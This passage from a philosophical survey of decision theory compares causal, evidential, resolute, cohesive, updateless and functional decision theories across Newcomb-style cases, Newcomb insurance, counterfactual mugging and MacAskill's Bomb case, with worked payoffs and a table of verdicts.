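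Uzan-Milofsky (2009), in *Shall We Be Resolute?*, goes further than Verbeek and argues that the kind of rationality Gauthier and McClennen propose is inferior to the standard kind and isn't self-sufficient. She writes about cooperation between people, so her argument bears on Newcomb's problem only if a person's earlier and later selves are enough like two people.

One-boxers put the point about success as a taunt: "why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a defender of CDT, replied on behalf of two-boxers, and some readers take him to mean that the predictor rewards irrationality. On Greene's more careful reading, the predictor rewards people he expects to take one box, and Lewis thinks that taking one box is irrational. Two-boxers should then accept that rational agents end up poorer here.

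The distinction matters because anyone can invent a situation in which being rational leaves people worse off. Chappell imagines a demon who tortures people for being too rational, and Pruss a madman who tortures everyone who holds some correct principle. Neither case shows which principles are correct. Greene excludes such cases from his tests of decision theories because he holds that rewards must not depend on which theory an agent uses. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor responds to the choice it expects, so someone who takes one box out of superstition does as well as someone who follows McClennen's theory.

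Greene's two experiments, described in the previous section, explain why both sides can claim success. He prefers the one that varies the decision theory, which favours one-boxers, because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a handicap. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the ones who tend to do best should be the most rational. Premise 3 needs this kind of support. But he grants that someone who cares only about the effects of acts has no puzzle to solve, and the experiments can't establish that she should care about anything else.

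### A dominated strategy for the causal chooser

Two-boxers have their own taunt, that the one-boxer could have had $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Arif Ahmed devised the Newcomb insurance problem to show that followers of CDT are open to the same criticism. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, analyses the problem in detail and defends CDT.

The opaque box now holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or both, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. She knows about the bets from the start. Her total winnings are:

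| Strategy | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Both bets are fair if the predictor is right 75% of the time. Suppose he is right 80% of the time. Then betting "right" gains the chooser $5 on average (0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75) and betting "wrong" loses her $5. A causal chooser who reasons backwards sees that she will bet "right" whichever boxes she takes, so she considers only the first and third rows. She takes one box if she thinks a one-box forecast is more likely than not, and otherwise takes both.

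Either way, she ends up with a dominated strategy, although she followed CDT at every step. Whatever the forecast, "both boxes, bet 'wrong'" pays $50 more than the first row, and "one box, bet 'wrong'" pays $50 more than the third.

The taunt also applies to a resolute chooser. If she plans before the forecast, her best plan is the first row, which is worth $85 at 80% accuracy (0.8 × $125 − 0.2 × $75), even though the fourth row dominates it. But she never accepted that she should choose by dominance given the forecast, because her plan helps to determine the forecast. The causal chooser does accept this principle and rejects one-boxing because of it.

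Neal replies that the problem can't arise by ordinary means. Suppose a follower of CDT compares whole strategies and trusts herself to carry one out. Only the second and fourth rows are undominated. As she leans towards taking both boxes, she becomes more confident that the predictor forecast this, which makes taking one box look better. The reverse happens as she leans towards one box. Neal imagines her repeatedly pressing a button to switch her provisional choice until a hidden timer runs out. Her final choice is effectively random, and he argues that no predictor could forecast it well enough without simulating her thoughts in detail. If the predictor does simulate them, she can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. Neal argues that CDT then recommends taking one box and betting "right", as EDT does.

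However, this instability affects an agent who compares whole strategies. Neal accepts that the backward reasoner can settle on a choice, because leaning towards one box makes her more confident of a one-box forecast, which supports taking one box. He doubts that her first impression of the forecast should influence her choice so much, but if it does, she still ends up $50 short.

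## Actual resolutions, hypothetical resolutions and policy selection

The argument for one-boxing does not apply to an agent who, as in the usual version of the problem, first learns of the game after the prediction. She has no plan to keep, so she judges the acts afresh. Greene points out that resolute choice then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

This is awkward for McClennen, who recommends resolute choice because resolute agents do better. The predictor forecasts what the agent will do whether or not anyone has told her about the game. If two resolute choosers reason in exactly the same way but only one gets a warning, she can expect $990,000 and the other can expect $11,000.

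### What she would have resolved

According to Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen allowed in a footnote that an agent who made no resolution might still consider "what one would have resolved to do at some antecedent point" had she thought about it. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, quotes the same footnote and adds that McClennen did not develop the idea. Piper thinks McClennen's theory implies this idea. On her reading, resolute choice is justified even when it doesn't maximise utility, which makes it something like a Kantian law of rationality. McClennen, however, resisted separating resolute choice from its practical benefits.

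On this reading, an agent who first hears of the game on Friday can ask what she would have resolved on Tuesday, and take one box. But McClennen's talk of cooperation between selves no longer fits, because no earlier self relied on her. Somebody must also specify when she would have made the hypothetical resolution and what she would have known then, whereas an actual resolution settles both. These details can change the answer, since on Thursday she would have resolved to take both boxes.

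Andreou (2008) argues in *The Newxin puzzle* that revising the theory of rationality so that rational agents succeed leads to a more radical revision than the debate had suggested. As Greene describes them, Newxin puzzles are Newcomb problems in which the agent had no warning of the prediction and can already see what the predictor has done. The agent therefore has no earlier plan to follow, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. If she should still leave the $1,000 behind, the reason must come from a plan that nobody made. Revisers who reject this must accept that rationality is sometimes a handicap, which was their objection to the orthodox theory.

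### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's cohesive decision theory accepts plans that nobody made. Its agent compares comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, where a decision problem consists of her current credences (degrees of belief), her utilities and the available acts. The value of a strategy *S* is

CoEU(*S*) = Σᵢ *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *S*) × *u*(*w*ᵢ)

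The *w*ᵢ are the possible worlds, *u* gives the utility of each, and *ic* is the agent's initial credence function. The colon is a placeholder that the evidential and causal versions interpret differently. In the evidential version, *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *S*) is her initial credence in *w*ᵢ given that she follows *S*. In the causal version, it measures how likely *S* would be to bring *w*ᵢ about. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem.

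Meacham stresses that this takes no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. What the agent has learned still affects what she should do, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief. He also considers the objection that she should do what is reasonable by her current credences rather than her initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility now, the objection assumes what is in dispute, and he would judge the theory by its verdicts.

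It isn't obvious which of an agent's credences count as initial. The first ones she ever had seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have with no evidence.

Greene requires the theory to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the Smoking Lesion. He thinks the evidential version fails to recommend smoking. The causal version does recommend it, but may not recommend one-boxing, because an agent with no evidence doesn't know what day it is. Suppose the predictor is nearly perfect and makes the forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. Let *x* be the agent's initial credence that it is earlier than that. If it is, a one-boxing strategy can influence the forecast and earns her $999,000 more than a two-boxing one. If it isn't, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore the better strategy only if 999,000*x* > 1,000(1 − *x*), which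 means *x* must exceed 0.001.

That threshold is low, but the theory's recommendation now depends on things that seem irrelevant. If the forecast comes near the start of the period in which she might be living, *x* can fall below 0.001, and the theory recommends two-boxing. If the transparent box holds more than $500,000, even a credence of one half is too low. One-boxers still end up richer in both cases. Greene also doubts that someone without any evidence about the date would have a definite credence about it.

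In *Rationality and Success*, Greene argues that Meacham changes the wrong thing. The agent's difficulty comes from her position in time, since her plan stops mattering once the forecast exists, but ur-priors take away her information instead. Greene's proposal, "inceptive maximization", evaluates plans from the beginning. That doesn't obviously help if the predictor acted before she was born. In his later paper, Greene sets such cases aside because no decision theory she adopts could affect the forecast, so comparing payoffs would test whatever produced her rather than her rationality.

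Unlike a hypothetical resolution, an actual one can require an agent to follow a particular plan when no plan is best. In a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the last, and she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. She could have stayed in Eden by stopping after any finite number, but no stopping point is best, because one more piece is always better. Cohesive theory therefore permits her to stop without requiring it. As Meacham notes, theories like McClennen's do require it if she planned to stop at a particular piece.

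Meacham doesn't endorse his theory outright, and he lists some odd results. In one case, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will probably drink if she goes. On his theory, she should go, because "go and don't drink" is the best strategy, and the theory evaluates a strategy on the assumption that she follows it, however unlikely that is.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

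The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An ordinary agent observes something, updates her beliefs, and then picks the act that looks best. An updateless agent considers whole policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation she might make. She evaluates them using the probabilities she had before observing anything, and then does what the best policy assigns to her actual observation.

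Counterfactual mugging is a more extreme case. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he explains the setup and asks for the $100. Both CDT and EDT recommend refusing, since she knows that she isn't getting the $10,000. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. UDT recommends paying, even though the agent knows she will get nothing in return, whereas a one-boxer usually gets a million dollars.

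Functional decision theory (FDT) adds an explanation of why the forecast depends on her. It treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure and compares what would happen if the procedure produced each possible output wherever anyone runs or models it. Two calculators give the same answer to 7 × 8 regardless of which was switched on first. Similarly, even a century-old forecast depends on her procedure's output if the predictor made it by modelling that procedure. A forecast based only on, say, her birthplace would not depend on that output.

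Greene suggests that FDT may solve the problem he found in cohesive theory, because it doesn't rely on the agent's place in time. He quotes two of its proponents, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky: "FDT agents simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act." He leaves open whether the theory achieves this.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the differences in three formulas for the expected utility of a choice:

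- CDT: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *Obs*]
- EDT: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *Obs*]
- FDT: E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)]

*U* is utility, *D* is the act, *D̃* is the rule that produces the act, and *Obs* is what the agent has observed. "Do" before a variable means setting it from outside, which changes its effects but not its causes. CDT applies "do" to the act, while EDT treats the act as something the agent learns. FDT applies "do" to the rule and leaves out what the agent has observed.

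FDT takes one box when both boxes are transparent because it leaves out the observation. The agent sees the million but evaluates her rule as if she hadn't, so the rule can still make a difference to whether the million is there. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless version of CDT would do the same. FDT's special notion of dependence matters in other cases, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program with the same source code as the agent. A physical change to her own program would not affect the copy, so causal reasoning favours defection. But she cooperates if she thinks of herself as determining what the shared code does wherever it runs.

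Whether the best policy allows exceptions depends on what the predictor forecasts. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the transparent problem, he fills the box if he predicts that she would take only that box *upon seeing the million*, so she can plan to take both boxes if the big one is empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, that policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, or $10 more than always taking one. Making an exception for an empty box was expensive in the version discussed earlier because the predictor also considered what she would do in that case.

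Policy selection also differs from seeking good news. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly, and knows whether there is a scandal, demands $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the demand arrives, paying would be excellent news, because it would mean that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. Judged in advance, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing has an expected loss of $0.6 million.

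Soares and Fallenstein care about such cases because other parties may be able to read an AI system's source code, which makes accurate prediction more plausible for AI systems than for people. They acknowledge that UDT is incomplete. A deterministic program produces exactly one output, so asking what would happen if it produced another means reasoning about something impossible, and they write that no satisfactory account of this reasoning exists. UDT also needs a starting set of beliefs, and it is unclear how much those should include. If the mugger uses a digit of π instead of a coin, an agent who starts out knowing the digit has no reason to pay.

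### Keeping a plan and choosing a standpoint

Discussions of these theories often merge two questions: whether an agent should carry out a plan when another act now looks better, and which state of information she should use to judge plans. Resolute choice mainly answers the first question, and UDT answers the second.

A resolute chooser and an updateless agent act differently in a modified version of the mugging case. Suppose the agent hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, but an hour before the predictor asks for money. She has time to make a resolution, and the best one available is to refuse. A resolute chooser makes that resolution and keeps it. An updateless agent pays, because she judges policies as if she hadn't seen the coin. She doesn't need any loyalty to her past decisions, because she starts from the same probabilities each time she works the problem out and so gets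 the same answer.

Resolute choice therefore only partly anticipated UDT. McClennen argued nearly twenty years earlier that a good plan can override an act that looks better at the time, and an agent with enough warning will behave the same way on either theory. But his theory evaluates plans from whatever point the agent actually made a resolution, and only the footnote about hypothetical resolutions suggests going beyond this. Meacham's theory is much closer to UDT, since it amounts to applying CDT or EDT to whole policies using the agent's initial credences. Neither McClennen nor Meacham treats the agent as a procedure that may also be running in the predictor's model. Spohn comes closer to that by letting the decision cause the prediction, but he means ordinary causation, so the agent must already have decided when the predictor acts.

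Resolute choice also allows a wider range of preferences. McClennen designed it for agents who violate expected utility theory, whereas UDT and FDT normally assume the agent maximises expected utility.

### Verdicts in five cases

The table assumes that the sophisticated chooser follows CDT and can't bind herself, and that the forecast works by modelling the agent's decision procedure. As before, *x* is her initial credence that she is living before the forecast.

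| Case | Sophisticated CDT | Resolute choice | Cohesive theory (causal) | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, forewarned | Both boxes | One box | One box if *x* > 0.001 | One box |
| Newcomb, not forewarned | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box if *x* > 0.001 | One box |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Both boxes | One box only if she resolved beforehand | One box if *x* > 0.001 | One box |
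| Forecast made before her birth | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Pays only if she resolved beforehand | Pays if *x* > 0.01 | Pays |

The threshold for the mugging comes from the same reasoning as Greene's. On average, a policy of paying costs $50 and brings in $5,000 only if the forecast is still to come, so *x* must exceed 1%. When the forecast precedes her birth, *x* is zero because no moment of her life comes before it. The evidential version of cohesive theory has no such thresholds and agrees with UDT and FDT in every row, but according to Greene it also implies that people should not smoke in the Smoking Lesion.

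Of the theories compared here, UDT and FDT do best against predictors. Resolute choice does as well only if the agent learns about the problem early enough to make a resolution before the prediction.

### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case to show the drawback of this record. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there if and only if he predicted that she would take Right on seeing it. He makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and nobody will ever predict her again.

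CDT and EDT recommend that she pay the $100, while FDT and UDT recommend that she take Left. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that and left the box empty, so she saves $100 and has a one in 10²⁴ chance of dying. That is the better policy unless avoiding this death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars to her. MacAskill finds the recommendation to take Left plainly wrong, because the agent knows that she is in the one case where the policy kills her.

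Defenders reply that the example focuses on an outcome that people with this policy almost never face. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100 each. People take much larger risks to save $100 when they drive across town for a cheaper television. Defenders also suspect that people who find taking Left absurd don't accept the set-up, because anyone who saw the bomb should conclude much more readily that she had been misinformed about the predictor than that it had made such an improbable mistake.

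That second reply may explain why the case feels so bad, but MacAskill can stipulate that the agent is certain of the facts. The first reply shows that Left is the better policy to have. MacAskill can accept this, but he denies that it gives someone looking at the bomb a reason to choose Left. The dispute is again about separability, with a life at stake instead of $1,000.

Resolute choice faces the same problem if the agent is forewarned. An agent who learned the rules in advance could have resolved to take Left, and since she foresaw the tiny chance of a bomb, finding one does not release her from the plan. McClennen's idea of cooperation offers her a way out that UDT and FDT lack, because the later self is supposed to gain from the plan too, and the self who faces the bomb only loses by it. But the predictor would have foreseen this exception and put the bomb in Left, so she would have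 to take Right and lose $100.
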